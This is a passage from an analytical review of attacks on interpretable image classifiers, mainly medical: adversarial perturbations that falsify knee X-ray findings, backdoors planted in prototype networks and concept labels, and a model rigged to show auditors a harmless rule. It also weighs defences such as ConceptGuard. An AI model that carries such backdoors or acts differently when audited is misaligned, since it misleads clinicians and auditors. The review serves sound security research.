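| Hybrid | 54% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Joint, defended | 5% | 0.006 | 0.44 |
| Hybrid, defended | 1% | 0.002 | 0.45 |

When the attacker could change each pixel twice as much, the defended hybrid model's rate stayed at 1%, while the undefended joint model's rose from 62% to 74%. The defended model's grades were less accurate, with an error of 0.45, about what Koh and colleagues measured for a standard network with no concepts. Its concept estimates on ordinary X-rays were slightly better, with the typical error falling from 0.58 to 0.53, so the trade-off looks good for knees.

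The defence looks worse on birds. With it, the share of birds assigned to the wrong species rose from 21% to 28%, and the share of wrong traits from 11% to 18%. The removal attack still flipped 23% of traits in the defended hybrid model, and 36% with larger pixel changes. It would be hard to persuade a hospital to adopt a defence that reduces accuracy this much and still lets so many attacks succeed.

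The knee result may overstate how well the defence works. Under the combined attack, the defended model's concepts moved by only 0.002 on average, yet the same method was far less effective on birds. Training may have flattened the model's response right around each X-ray. The attack follows the slope of that response, so where the response is flat, the attack has no direction to follow, even if a damaging change exists a little further off. An attacker who knew about the defence could try a different search, for instance by building the perturbation on an undefended copy of the model. Defences for ordinary image classifiers have often failed that way. Sinha and colleagues tested theirs only against their own attacks, so the 1% rate is for an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence.

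### Later tests on medical images

Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis*, tested newer concept models on photographs of skin lesions, CT scans for Covid-19, images of blood cells, and retinal scans. Their standard model is a "label-free" concept bottleneck model, in which software chooses the concepts and matches them to a trained network, so nobody has to label concepts by hand. They perturbed the images with a common step-by-step attack at three strengths and measured how far the list of concept values moved, as a share of its original length. These are the results at the middle strength:

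| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Concept shift, standard model | Concept shift, defended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 93.6% | 90.1% | 37% | 16% |
| Covid-19 CT | just under 80% | 68.0% | 67% | 64% |
| Blood cells | 95.0% | 80.5% | 63% | 44% |
| Retinal scans | 97.5% | 91.9% | 39% | 35% |

The weakness remained. The skin lesion results come closest to the knee experiment, because the concept values moved by more than a third while accuracy fell by only 3.5 percentage points. But Hu and colleagues didn't hold the answers fixed or count how many individual findings flipped, so their percentages can't be compared with the 62%. Accuracy also didn't reflect all of the harm. At the highest strength, the standard model still classified 88.7% of skin lesions correctly, but its sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, had fallen from 89% to 68%.

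Their defended model adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a denoising program, which tends to remove the attacker's pattern too. This helped a lot on skin lesions and very little on the Covid-19 and retinal scans. The model also passes features of the image straight to the final layer, alongside the concepts. This improves accuracy, but the concept list no longer accounts for the whole answer, so an attacker may find it easier to change the list without changing the answer.

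Sinha and Zhang's survey compares ten concept model designs and marks only two as robust to perturbations. Each of the ten has at least one of the weaknesses the survey covers. The survey is not entirely independent of the knee study, which Sanchit Sinha also led.

Concept values can be unreliable even without an attacker. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) audited two systems that report concepts such as lesions and blood vessels in photographs of the retina. They altered parts of the images and measured how the concept values responded. Reliability varied between concepts and between systems, and one system was steadier than the other under some kinds of image artefact. They also warn that a model can link a concept to an irrelevant mark, such as a logo or text on the image. A hospital that saw the findings change on a few images might therefore have trouble telling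 whether the cause was an attack or a new camera that prints text in the corner.

### Moving a heat map

Researchers had attacked explanations in this way before anyone tried it on concepts. In 2019 Ghorbani, Abid and Zou altered images so that the saliency map changed while the classification did not, and Dombrowski and colleagues found another way to do it. Many saliency maps show the gradient, or slope, of the model's output. Like two neighbouring points on a crumpled sheet of paper, two nearly identical images can have almost the same output but very different slopes, so a tiny change to an image can alter the map substantially while barely changing the output.

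The early attacks needed access to the model's internals. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) needs only the model's outputs and explanations. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog" and its second choice is "cat", the attacker takes a picture that the model classifies as a cat with high confidence, uses the explanation for that picture to find the pixels that matter most, and blends them faintly into the dog photograph. The label stays "dog", but the heat map changes.

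They tried this on ordinary photographs with two networks, ResNet-18 and the newer ViT-B16, and compared it with adding random noise. The percentages below are for DeepLIFT SHAP, one of their three explanation methods. Each is the total change in the map divided by the total of the original map, so it can exceed 100%.

| Network | Strength | Change from attack | Change from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
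| ResNet-18 | Weakest | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Medium | 63.0% | 59.8% |
| ViT-B16 | Weakest | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| ViT-B16 | Medium | 130.6% | 73.6% |

At medium strength, the models' confidence in the original label changed by less than 4 percentage points. On ViT-B16, the attack clearly changed the maps more than noise did. On ResNet-18, it changed them little more than noise at medium strength and less than noise at the weakest, so most of the effect on that model comes from maps that are fragile anyway. Pesce and colleagues used no medical images, and they used a formula instead of human viewers to judge how similar the pictures looked. It is also impossible to tell from a large total change whether the highlighted area moved from one organ to another or just became more speckled.

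A heat map is easier to attack in principle than a concept list. A separate calculation produces the map after the model has reached its answer, so the attacker can change the map without making changes that offset each other. In a strict concept bottleneck model, the false findings must still add up to the same grade, yet the attack on knee X-rays succeeded for most concepts. The concept layer did not create this kind of attack, which already worked on opaque models with explanations attached, but it does make the forgery more specific. A doctor has to interpret a smudge over the knee joint, whereas "large bone spur, outer thigh bone" is already worded as a finding.

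### What a doctor might do with a false finding

Sinha and colleagues suggest that a false bone spur could lead to expensive medicines or even surgery for a problem that doesn't exist. No clinician took part in the study, so this is conjecture. Surgery for a single spur seems unlikely, because surgeons decide mainly on pain, disability and their own reading of the images.

An attack could more plausibly cause harm by changing where the damage appears to be. The Kellgren-Lawrence grade describes the whole knee, but the concepts separate the inner side from the outer. A surgeon can replace only the inner half of a knee if the outer half is healthy. An attack that added narrowing on the outer side and reduced it on the inner side could therefore point towards a different operation without changing the grade. Harm would still require the surgeon to rely on the software's list more than a careful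 surgeon should, and Sinha and colleagues did not test that swap.

In an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists found more lung lesions with saliency overlays, which is some evidence that clinicians use explanations. Radiologists might follow doctored overlays too, but the experiment used only genuine ones. A fair test would give radiologists attacked X-rays with the correct grade but false findings, and compare their treatment plans with plans made from the untouched images.

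The unchanged grade may make the false findings more convincing. A radiologist who agrees with the grade has less reason to check ten sub-scores. If she does check them, she could easily put a false "slight narrowing" down to an ordinary difference of opinion. *ClinNet* (2026), a paper on automated knee grading, cites studies in which expert readers disagreed with one another and with their own earlier readings, most of all in early disease.

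Correcting the list can also backfire. In the skin-lesion table, the total after the combined attack is 3.5. Suppose the dermatologist notices that the lesion isn't asymmetric and sets that value back to 0.2. The total falls to 2.8 and the lesion loses its flag, which it should have kept. The attack used two false values that offset each other, and she corrected only one. She would also have to notice the missing border, and people are generally worse at spotting what a list leaves out. Koh and colleagues found that correcting two knee concepts made the grades more accurate, but their X-rays had ordinary errors that weren't chosen to cancel out.

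It is less clear who would use this attack. The attacker needs the model's weights, or a close copy of the model, and a way to alter the image between the scanner and the software. A doctor who controls the patient's record could more easily type in a false finding, as the staff in Göttingen did when they reported dialysis that never happened. The attack would suit someone who wants the false finding to come from the software, such as a clinic that has to justify an operation to an insurer. The insurer could catch this by having a radiologist check the software's findings against a sample of the original X-rays, but not by checking the grades.

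## Skin lesions and bone X-rays: misleading explanations

The attack on knee X-rays kept the grade and falsified the findings. An attacker can also change a diagnosis while the explanation still looks sensible. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, did this to a prototype network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The attacker has to take part in training the network, after which a small mark in a photograph usually reverses the diagnosis.

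### How a prototype network classifies

The best-known prototype network is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Rudin, Barnett and others published in 2019. An ordinary image network, called the encoder, divides a photograph into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A prototype is a list of numbers of the same length. For each prototype, the network finds the patch whose numbers are closest to the prototype's and records a score for how closely they match. The final layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each class.

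During training, a step called projection replaces each prototype with the numbers that represent the nearest patch from a training photograph, so that the prototype can be shown as an image. To explain why the network identified a bird as a certain species, the system shows the user a patch of the new bird beside a patch of a known one, with the match score.

PIP-Net, a 2023 design by Meike Nauta and colleagues, has no projection step. Its encoder directly scores how strongly each prototype appears in an image, from 0 to 1. People interpret a prototype by looking at the stored patches that score highest on it. A rectangle or heat map on the new image marks where the network found the prototype. Nauta's team has applied the design to skin photographs and X-rays.

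Here is an invented example with four prototypes. The last two columns show the same photograph after an attacker adds a mark in the corner.

| What the prototype's patches seem to show | Counts towards | Weight | Match | Points | Match with mark | Points with mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, ragged edge | Malignant | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Blue-grey area | Malignant | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
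| Even brown colour | Benign | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Smooth edge | Benign | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Total for malignant | | | | 3.9 | | 3.9 |
| Total for benign | | | | 1.9 | | 4.3 |

The descriptions in the first column are a viewer's guesses. Unlike a concept bottleneck model, the network produces numbers and pictures but doesn't name the features they represent. Another viewer might decide that the common feature of the patches for "dark, ragged edge" is their colour.

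### A mark that reverses the diagnosis

Baniecki and Biecek started from a normally trained PIP-Net and trained it further on the same images plus copies with a small mark and the opposite label. A crude backdoor of this kind is easy to spot because one prototype begins to match the mark and a rectangle appears around it. So they also trained the encoder to keep its output for a marked image close to the original network's output for the unmarked one. They call this a disguising attack. In the other version, the red herring, they dropped this requirement for marked images, so the network could display different evidence for its new answer.

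The final layer receives only the match scores, so the answer can't change unless at least one score does. In the invented example, the mark raises the match for "smooth edge" from 0.1 to 0.9 and leaves the other scores unchanged, which pushes the benign total above the malignant one. The dermatologist sees the ragged edge highlighted as before, along with a plausible stretch of smooth edge, but no rectangle around the mark. In one of the real examples, a single plausible prototype also accounted for the whole change.

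A mark in the corner of an image can change a match in the middle because the encoder's numbers for a patch also depend on the surrounding area, often on much of the image. The rectangle shows where the match is strongest, but not everything that produced it. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on prototype networks, lists this mismatch among the field's open problems.

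The skin photographs came from the public collection ISIC 2019 and the bone X-rays from another, MURA. The two collections contain about 74,000 images. The network had to classify each X-ray as normal or abnormal. Before the attack, the networks classified 86–88% of the skin images and 81–83% of the X-rays correctly. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy they lost on ordinary images, and the attack success rate, which here is the share of marked images whose diagnosis changed. Each figure is an average of three runs.

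| Images | Encoder | Accuracy lost, disguised | Success, disguised | Accuracy lost, red herring | Success, red herring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | ResNet-18 | 2.0 | 87.8% | 0.5 | 89.1% |
| Skin | ResNet-50 | 4.8 | 81.6% | 1.2 | 90.5% |
| Skin | ConvNeXt-T | 0.1 | 91.0% | 0.0 | 97.3% |
| Bone | ResNet-18 | 4.5 | 77.1% | 6.4 | 77.9% |
| Bone | ResNet-50 | 5.3 | 74.6% | 2.7 | 84.5% |
| Bone | ConvNeXt-T | 2.4 | 83.6% | 0.4 | 95.8% |

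ConvNeXt, the newest and most accurate of the three encoders, was also the easiest to attack. Under the disguising attack, its accuracy on skin lesions fell from 87.6% to 87.5%, too little for a buyer to notice. The attack was more difficult on the bone X-rays and with the two older ResNet encoders. Baniecki and Biecek attribute this to the ResNets being harder to train for any purpose. A five-point loss might make a buyer suspicious, but only if they have a clean version for comparison.

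They also measured how far the backdoored encoder's numbers were from the original encoder's. In the disguising attack, the distance was about 1.3 times as large for marked images as for unmarked ones. In the red herring attack, it was 26 times as large on average, and for ConvNeXt it was 39 times as large on skin images and 88 times on bone images. The red herring attack is therefore better for reversing diagnoses but easier to detect if someone can compare the two explanations, which a doctor who has only the marked image cannot do.

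Most failures of the attack involved one particular mark or one position, and in those cases the explanation sometimes highlighted the mark. The "malignant" label was also crude. It covered every lesion in the collection except ordinary moles, including a large group of unknown type, so it did not match the diagnoses a dermatologist would make. No dermatologist judged the doctored explanations. The evidence that they look convincing is the measured distance and a set of printed examples, which do look convincing.

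The attacker needs full access to the model and some control over its training. A company that trains a model for a hospital has both, as does anyone who tampers with a public model before the hospital adapts it. A clinic could easily add the mark, since it takes the photographs.

### Why inspecting the prototypes does not help

Before buying such a model, a hospital could ask to see every prototype. The backdoored skin model with the ConvNeXt encoder used 70, so at ten patches each, a dermatologist could review all 700 patches in an afternoon. She would find nothing wrong, because the patches come from ordinary images that don't contain the mark.

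Inspection works much better on accidental flaws. In one set of skin photographs, coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions, and PIP-Net learned to treat them as a sign that a lesion is benign. Elhadri and colleagues show the resulting prototype, and the patches are easy to see because the displayed images contain them. An attacker can hide a deliberate flaw simply by leaving the marked copies out of the display.

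Checking the explanation of each new image doesn't solve the problem either, because the second training goal is to keep the mark out of the explanation. Changing the image would probably work better than studying the explanation. If cropping the edge of a photograph reverses the diagnosis, something at the edge affected it, even if the rectangles are elsewhere. A hospital could run that check automatically on every photograph, but cropping the edge wouldn't remove a mark on the lesion.

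PIP-Net is designed to abstain on unfamiliar images. All its weights are zero or positive, so an image that matches no prototype scores near zero for every class, and the network can abstain. Its designers reported good results, but Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce them. When they gave the skin and bone models photographs of birds, the models on average accepted about 65% of them as the kind of image they had been trained on, and never abstained as intended. A skin model that accepts photographs of birds is unlikely to reject a photograph of a mole with a small mark beside it.

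### A bird classifier with car parts for prototypes

In the second experiment, which needed no hidden mark, Baniecki and Biecek trained ProtoViT, a 2024 prototype network from a team that included Chen and Rudin, to recognise 200 species of birds. They then replaced all of its prototypes with the closest patches from photographs of cars and refitted the final layer. They also tried patches from 13 kinds of birds outside those 200.

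| Encoder | Accuracy with its own prototypes | With unfamiliar birds | With car parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With car parts, the best version was as accurate as the published original, which had reached 85.8% with the same encoder. The swap took some care, because simply using car photographs in the projection step lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 points. That may be why nobody had noticed the problem earlier.

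This works because the network compares lists of numbers, not pictures, and its final layer can use any reference points that are spread out well enough. Similarly, you can describe a town's position by its distances from a lighthouse, a quarry and a petrol station, even if the town resembles none of them. The largest ProtoViT display in the study had 2,000 such reference points. The photographs only illustrate these points, and deleting the photographs would not change the network's answers.

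Some of the matches look almost reasonable. For the least auklet, a small seabird, the most important evidence was the similarity between the bird's eye and a car headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. Black wings matched black car doors, and a blue bird matched blue bodywork.

Anyone reading these examples will start to see the resemblance, since an eye and a headlight are both round and shiny. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already expects. A prototype display encourages it by presenting two pictures as a match and leaving the viewer to supply the reason. The display doesn't show whether the network matched them by shape, by colour or by some pattern that people can't see.

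Real headlights would expose the manipulation to anyone who looked at the whole photograph. The unfamiliar birds are more worrying, because an eagle's wing beside a sparrow's wing looks like a good explanation, and accuracy was as high or nearly as high. A medical version might use patches from another hospital's patients or from a different disease. Nobody has tested whether doctors would notice the substitution.

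In the 2022 study *HIVE*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that visual explanations made ordinary viewers trust even incorrect predictions. They also measured a clear gap between people's judgments of similarity and the similarity scores of prototype networks. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce one of the study's examples, in which a network gave scores of 0.96 to 0.99 to pairs of bird parts that look quite different.

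People recommend prototypes because they suit the way people think, which also makes them persuasive. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) argues that people naturally classify things by comparing them with a typical example, and that they trust an explanation more the better it fits their existing ideas. It favours real prototypes because they tie the user's judgement to the model's own data. This is sensible when the prototypes accurately represent that data, but the car experiment broke the tie and the classifier worked nearly as well as before.

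### Hiding a biased rule from an audit

Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues had already shown in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a cheat could fool an auditor who relies on post-hoc explanations. SHAP, like LIME, gives each factor a share of the credit for a model's output. Both methods make many altered copies of one person's record and measure how the output changes.

The altered copies of a record that LIME and SHAP use to test a model often combine values that no real person has, such as an age of 19 and a twenty-year criminal record. Slack and colleagues trained a small program to tell these copies from real records, then sent real records to a rule that decided by race and copies to a rule that used a harmless factor. An auditor who ran LIME or SHAP on defendants' records from the COMPAS dataset would mostly have seen the harmless factor listed as the reason for the outcome,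 while the racist rule was applied to every real defendant. Volkswagen's diesel software similarly cut emissions when it detected a test.

In 2022 Domen Vreš and Marko Robnik-Šikonja published a defence that makes the altered copies resemble real records more closely, so they are harder for a rigged model to detect. An auditor who can read the code as well as query the model can also look for the switch. But the attacks have also spread. In 2023 Maximilian Noppel and colleagues planted backdoors in opaque image networks that changed the answer and the heat map together, and the attack on PIP-Net builds on theirs.

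In 2020 there was also an easy solution, which was to follow Rudin's advice and use a model that needs no separate explanation. That advice still holds for a points score, which has no hidden part that could contain a switch. Slack's trick wouldn't work on PIP-Net either, because its display shows the same match scores that produce the answer. Unlike LIME's explanation of the biased model, which was false, the backdoored PIP-Net's explanation correctly shows how its final layer works, but it leaves out why the scores are what they are. That is arguably harder to catch, since an auditor could check every multiplication and find it correct.

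### Are prototype networks interpretable?

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". They accept that prototypes are useful for visualising a network and questioning its reasoning, but object to citing interpretability as a reason to prefer these networks over opaque ones in high-stakes decisions.

The designers' best answer is that people can find and remove flaws in a prototype network. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Rudin, Chen and Barnett, built a tool for this in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*. It calculates a large set of about equally accurate final layers, so when a user rejects a prototype, the tool can switch within seconds to a layer that doesn't use it.

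They tested it on a bird classifier, having added coloured squares to the training photographs for half of the species. They asked 31 people with no special training to remove every prototype that focused on a square, a kind of correction that an opaque network does not allow. On average, the participants removed 81 prototypes in 34 minutes, and accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

However, the participants knew what to look for, and the squares were in the pictures. The tool would also let someone delete car parts, but it can't help with a mark that appears in no picture. In a second test, on skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues found that 10 of a model's 21 prototypes either ignored the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised accuracy slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%, but removing the tenth as well would have cut it to 57.9%. The model depended heavily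 on this tenth prototype, which seemed to have nothing to do with the lesion, and its designers kept it. They deserve credit for building a tool that revealed the problem, but a doctor reading the model's explanations still wouldn't know what the tenth prototype meant.

Other designers have come closer to the critics' view. *This looks like what?*, a survey co-written by designers of PIP-Net and ProtoPool, another well-known prototype network, states that such models "are not intrinsically interpretable in practice", because the network picks its own prototypes and nothing ensures that these mean anything to people. Elsewhere the survey still describes the models as intrinsically interpretable, which suggests that the field hasn't settled on what the phrase means. It also reports that none of the 53 papers it covers deals with safety and use in practice. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025),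 which tries to improve PIP-Net, notes that the network's users often meet prototypes that mix several ideas.

Rudin's group still calls the explanations faithful. But Moffett, Willard and colleagues, in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, concede that prototype networks are hard to understand because they contain so many prototypes. They changed how the network measures closeness, and people in a user study found the new version's matches more similar by 3 to 2. This improves the display but doesn't address the problem in the car experiment, because ProtoViT already measured closeness that way when it matched an eye to a headlight.

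An independent comparison, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025), tested ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four sets of photographs. PIP-Net was the most accurate, its prototypes were the most distinct, and they moved least when the researchers changed the brightness or added noise and blur. The other two networks mostly encoded general shape and colour, which fits the example of the blue bird and the blue car. Even so, a typical bird photograph activated about 68 of PIP-Net's prototypes and more than 1,300 of ProtoPNet's, far more than anyone will read. PIP-Net is also the network with the backdoor, and its stability under blur and noise is little evidence that it would resist an attacker who controls its training.

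Prototype networks also seem to be no safer against ordinary adversarial perturbations. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) tested them on scanned ballots and found that, judged by accuracy alone, they were as vulnerable as ordinary models to attackers who could only query the model.

The clearest evidence against calling these networks uninterpretable comes from outside medicine. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study in which two groups of 25 people had to anticipate what a program would do in a car-racing game. Those who saw prototypes anticipated its failures better than those who saw no explanation, but they didn't report feeling more confident. This is reassuring, because a merely persuasive display would be expected to raise confidence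 without improving predictions. However, the program wasn't designed to mislead, and the study only compared prototypes with no explanation.

"Uninterpretable" is therefore too strong, but the critics are right about security. The pictures in a prototype network can help a person find mistakes that nobody tried to hide. She can also follow the network's last step, from the match scores to the answer, but not the step from the pixels to the match scores, where both attacks took place. The display deserves about as much trust as a good saliency map. For secure uses, Baniecki and Biecek prefer concept bottleneck models, because people choose and label the concepts in advance.

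## Tampered concept labels in training data

The hand-chosen concepts that Baniecki and Biecek trust need labels, and someone who can edit those labels can plant a backdoor. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic attempt at this in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, with a concept-level backdoor attack (CAT) and a stronger version (CAT+). The journal version, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026), adds a fuller test on altered photographs.

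The backdoor in the skin-lesion prototype network needed an attacker who took part in training. A CAT attacker only edits a small share of the training records, and someone else, who may be honest, then trains the model on them.

### How the edits plant a backdoor

Each training record has an image *x*, a list of concept labels *c* and a class label *y*. The attacker changes the labels but not the image, so (*x*, *c*, *y*) becomes (*x*, *c*′, *t*). The label *t* is the class the attacker wants the model to predict, and *c*′ is *c* with some concepts set to fixed values, which serve as the trigger.

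Suppose a hospital's records list 40 concepts for each skin photograph. In a few hundred records of malignant lesions, an attacker sets the same five concepts to the same values, such as "scaly surface: yes", and changes the diagnosis to benign. The final layer learns to predict "benign" when all five values are present, whatever the other 35 are. Few ordinary lesions have all five, so the model still does well on ordinary test photographs. If the final layer ever receives all five values for a malignant lesion, the model will probably call it benign.

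### Results on birds and animals

Lai and colleagues used photographs of the same 200 bird species as Koh and colleagues, with 116 concepts such as bill shape. The trigger set the values of 20 of these concepts. The attack success rate is the share of birds from other species that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen species when the trigger was present. Lai and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50 kinds of animals, with a trigger that set 17 of 85 concepts.

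| Records tampered | Birds: CAT success | Birds: CAT+ success | Birds: accuracy without trigger, CAT+ | Animals: CAT+ success | Animals: accuracy without trigger, CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 80.70% | | 84.68% |
| 2% | 24.36% | 77.65% | 80.26% | 25.32% | 82.87% |
| 5% | 35.90% | 87.51% | 78.82% | 45.37% | 80.62% |
| 10% | 59.28% | 93.01% | 75.53% | 65.32% | 76.99% |

The most worrying result in the table is for birds with 2% of the records tampered, because accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point and the trigger worked on more than three quarters of the birds. With 10% tampered, accuracy fell by five points, which is harder to hide. The attacker also has to pick the concepts well. When the researchers picked 20 at random, the success rate was only 5.78%, even with 10% of the records tampered.

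All the bird figures in the table are for one target species, the first on the list. Lai and colleagues tried 50 target species with 10% of the records tampered, and CAT+'s success rate ranged from 0.03% to 95.11%, with an average of about 34%. It was below 10% for 13 species and above 50% for 18. The species in the table had the second-highest rate of the 50. An attacker who needs one particular wrong answer therefore can't count on getting it, although they could test the attack on their own model first.

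The bird dataset was easier to attack than the animal dataset, and Lai and colleagues suggest that longer and more detailed concept lists give an attacker more room. Their test on fruit photographs doesn't fit this explanation. It used only 58 concepts, yet an attack that set eight of them succeeded 94.61% of the time with 2% of the records tampered. But most of the fruit photographs had no concept labels of their own, so the researchers generated labels from the averages for each kind of fruit. The fruit result is therefore weak evidence too, and it would be rash to assume that a short medical concept list is safe.

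### Why the edits are hard to see

The lists of concept labels are long. If an attacker changes 20 of 116 concepts in 2% of the records, at most one entry in 290 is false, so a person who checks entries one by one will rarely find a false one.

Concept labels are sparse, meaning that most concepts have the same value in most records. In a bird dataset, for example, a typical bird has only a few of the listed traits. An extra "yes" could come from an unusual bird or a careless annotator, and a reader has no strong expectation about any single entry.

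Many of the labels are also a matter of opinion. Two people can look at the same bill and disagree about its shape, as radiologists disagree about slight narrowing in a knee. Koh and colleagues had removed such disagreements by giving every bird of a species the same labels, chosen by majority vote. Lai and colleagues kept the disagreements, which makes their data more like medical data, where patients with the same diagnosis have different findings. It also makes false labels harder to notice, because an altered record would differ from the others of its species in the data Koh and colleagues used.

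To test whether people could spot the edits, Lai and colleagues gave three computer vision experts 60 records, half of them tampered with. The experts classified 52%, 48% and 48% of the records correctly, about what random guessing would achieve. Their F1 scores were 0.674, 0.340 and 0.061. F1 combines the share of flagged records that were tampered with and the share of tampered records that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1. Detailed results in the earlier version of the paper imply that the first expert flagged 59 of the 60 records. Flagging all 60 would have scored 0.667. One expert compared the task to looking for a needle in a haystack and complained that much of the data was mislabelled anyway.

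The test was harder than a real audit in one important way, because the instructions told the experts not to rely on the photographs or the species names. They were also not bird experts, and they saw 60 records instead of the whole dataset.

Software didn't find the backdoor either. Neural Cleanse, a standard tool, searches for a small pixel pattern that makes a model assign every image to one class. On a model with a CAT backdoor, it wrongly flagged two other species and missed the real target. This is unsurprising, because the attacker had not put a pixel pattern in the training images.

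### Getting the trigger into a photograph

To measure the success rates in the table, Lai and colleagues let the concept predictor process each test photograph, then overwrote its 20 concept values with the trigger and gave the result to the final layer. They acknowledge that a real attacker could not do this, because a user of the finished model can supply only an image. The 93.01% therefore measures how strongly the final layer has learned the trigger, not how often an attack through an image would succeed.

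In the journal version, Lai and colleagues tried to close this gap by training a second network to alter each photograph slightly so that the concept predictor would output the trigger values. This attack succeeded on 53.29% of the bird test set. The altered photographs scored 0.92 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

This figure needs some caution. The earlier version by Lai and colleagues, which describes the method as an initial demonstration, reports a fall from 59.28% to 53.29% for the weaker CAT attack. The journal version reports a fall from 93.01% to 53.29% for CAT+. Two different attacks are unlikely to have produced the same rate to two decimal places, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong.

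The attack on photographs also requires much more than editing the training data. The second network has to learn from the finished model's concept values, and someone then has to alter the photograph. The attack on knee X-rays needed similar access but no backdoor. Someone who can change 20 concept values by altering pixels might be able to make an untampered model predict the wrong species in the same way. Lai and colleagues don't compare the attack with and without the backdoor, so it is unclear how much the backdoor adds.

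An attacker can avoid altering pixels by choosing a trigger that already occurs in photographs. Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *C² Attack* on image classifiers built from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. They used software to find the training images in which a concept, such as a clock or a building, was most prominent, and gave those images the attacker's label. Mislabelling 1% of the images was enough. Unaltered photographs that strongly showed the concept then triggered the backdoor in about 90–94% of cases on the hardest of three image collections and in every case on the easiest. Five defences designed for conventional triggers left the success rate above 80%.

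*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to image-captioning systems, where a surfboard in the picture can trigger a planted phrase. Neither study used a concept bottleneck model, and Hu and Liao's attacker controlled the training as well as the data. Still, this kind of attack looks more practical for medicine, because a model that had learned to call lesions benign whenever hair covered them would fail on real patients without anyone altering their photographs.

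### Are backdoors easier to spot in concept models?

Baniecki and Biecek expect concept models to resist the kind of manipulation they carried out on prototypes, because training is stricter when every concept must match its labels. They also expect backdoors to be easier to spot, but they note that an attacker could exploit software-generated concept labels. Lai and colleagues believe almost the opposite, that the concept list gives the attacker a new place to hide an attack.

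In a concept model, the trigger has to pass through the concept layer, where a doctor can see it, whereas a prototype display could leave out the mark that caused the error. With a CAT backdoor, the screen would list "scaly surface" for a lesion that isn't scaly. The three experts failed to notice such entries, but they had been told not to compare them with the picture. A dermatologist would make that comparison, though perhaps not for all 116 concepts. It is at least realistic for the ten concepts of the knee model.

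The training records also contain evidence of tampering that was not part of the experts' task. The bird collection has only about 30 training photographs of each species. If an attacker relabels 2% of roughly 6,000 photographs as one species, that species will have about 150, most of them showing the wrong bird. Counting the photographs per species would reveal the change. The same 20 values would also recur in all 120 false records, which a simple search for repeated combinations might find. A combination that appears in 120 records with the same label is not rare, which weakens Lai and colleagues' argument that tampered records look like rare but natural combinations of traits. Counting would help less in medicine, where a model often has just two answers, because moving 2% of the records from malignant to benign would barely change the totals.

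An auditor might also find the backdoor in the final layer, if that layer is simple enough to read. If it just multiplies each concept by a weight, the chosen species would probably have large weights on traits it doesn't have. The models in the CAT experiments had an extra layer of 512 units between the concepts and the answer, so there were no such weights to read. Nobody seems to have tested the attack on a concept model with a plain weighted sum, the design that best fits the term "interpretable".

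On this evidence, Baniecki and Biecek are probably right about models with a short concept list and a simple final layer, as long as someone checks the list against the image. The list offers much less protection when a model has a hundred or more concepts and an unreadable final layer.

### ConceptGuard

*Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence called ConceptGuard. It groups concepts by the similarity of their wording, so the wing colours might end up together, and trains a separate classifier on each group. The classifiers' most common prediction becomes the final answer. The grouping is meant to split up the trigger so that no classifier receives all of it.

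In a skin model with seven groups, six might vote "malignant" and one "benign". A tampered concept belongs to only one group, so it can change at most one vote. The table shows the worst case, in which each tampered concept changes a different "malignant" vote.

| Tampered concepts | Malignant votes | Benign votes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | Malignant |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | Malignant |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Malignant |
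| 3 | 3 | 4 | Benign |

Each changed vote shortens the lead by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. The result is therefore certain to stay the same if the number of tampered concepts is at most half the lead, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Here the lead is five, so two tampered concepts cannot change the result. The result could also stay the same with more, if several of them fell into the same group.

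The proof of the guarantee assumes that a group's classifier has learned from clean data if none of the group's concepts were tampered with. CAT breaks this assumption because the attacker also changes class labels, which all the classifiers learn from. A group whose concepts are all genuine still receives records of malignant lesions marked "benign". The proof would hold against an attacker who changed only concept labels.

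Even without that problem, the guarantee would not cover the attacks in the experiments. On birds, Lai and colleagues used four groups, so a unanimous vote could survive at most two tampered concepts, and the trigger had 20. Covering 20 would take at least 40 groups of about three concepts each, which is hardly enough to tell 200 species apart. The measured results, with 5% of the records tampered, are much better than the guarantee:

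| Images | Attack | Groups | Success without defence | Success with ConceptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
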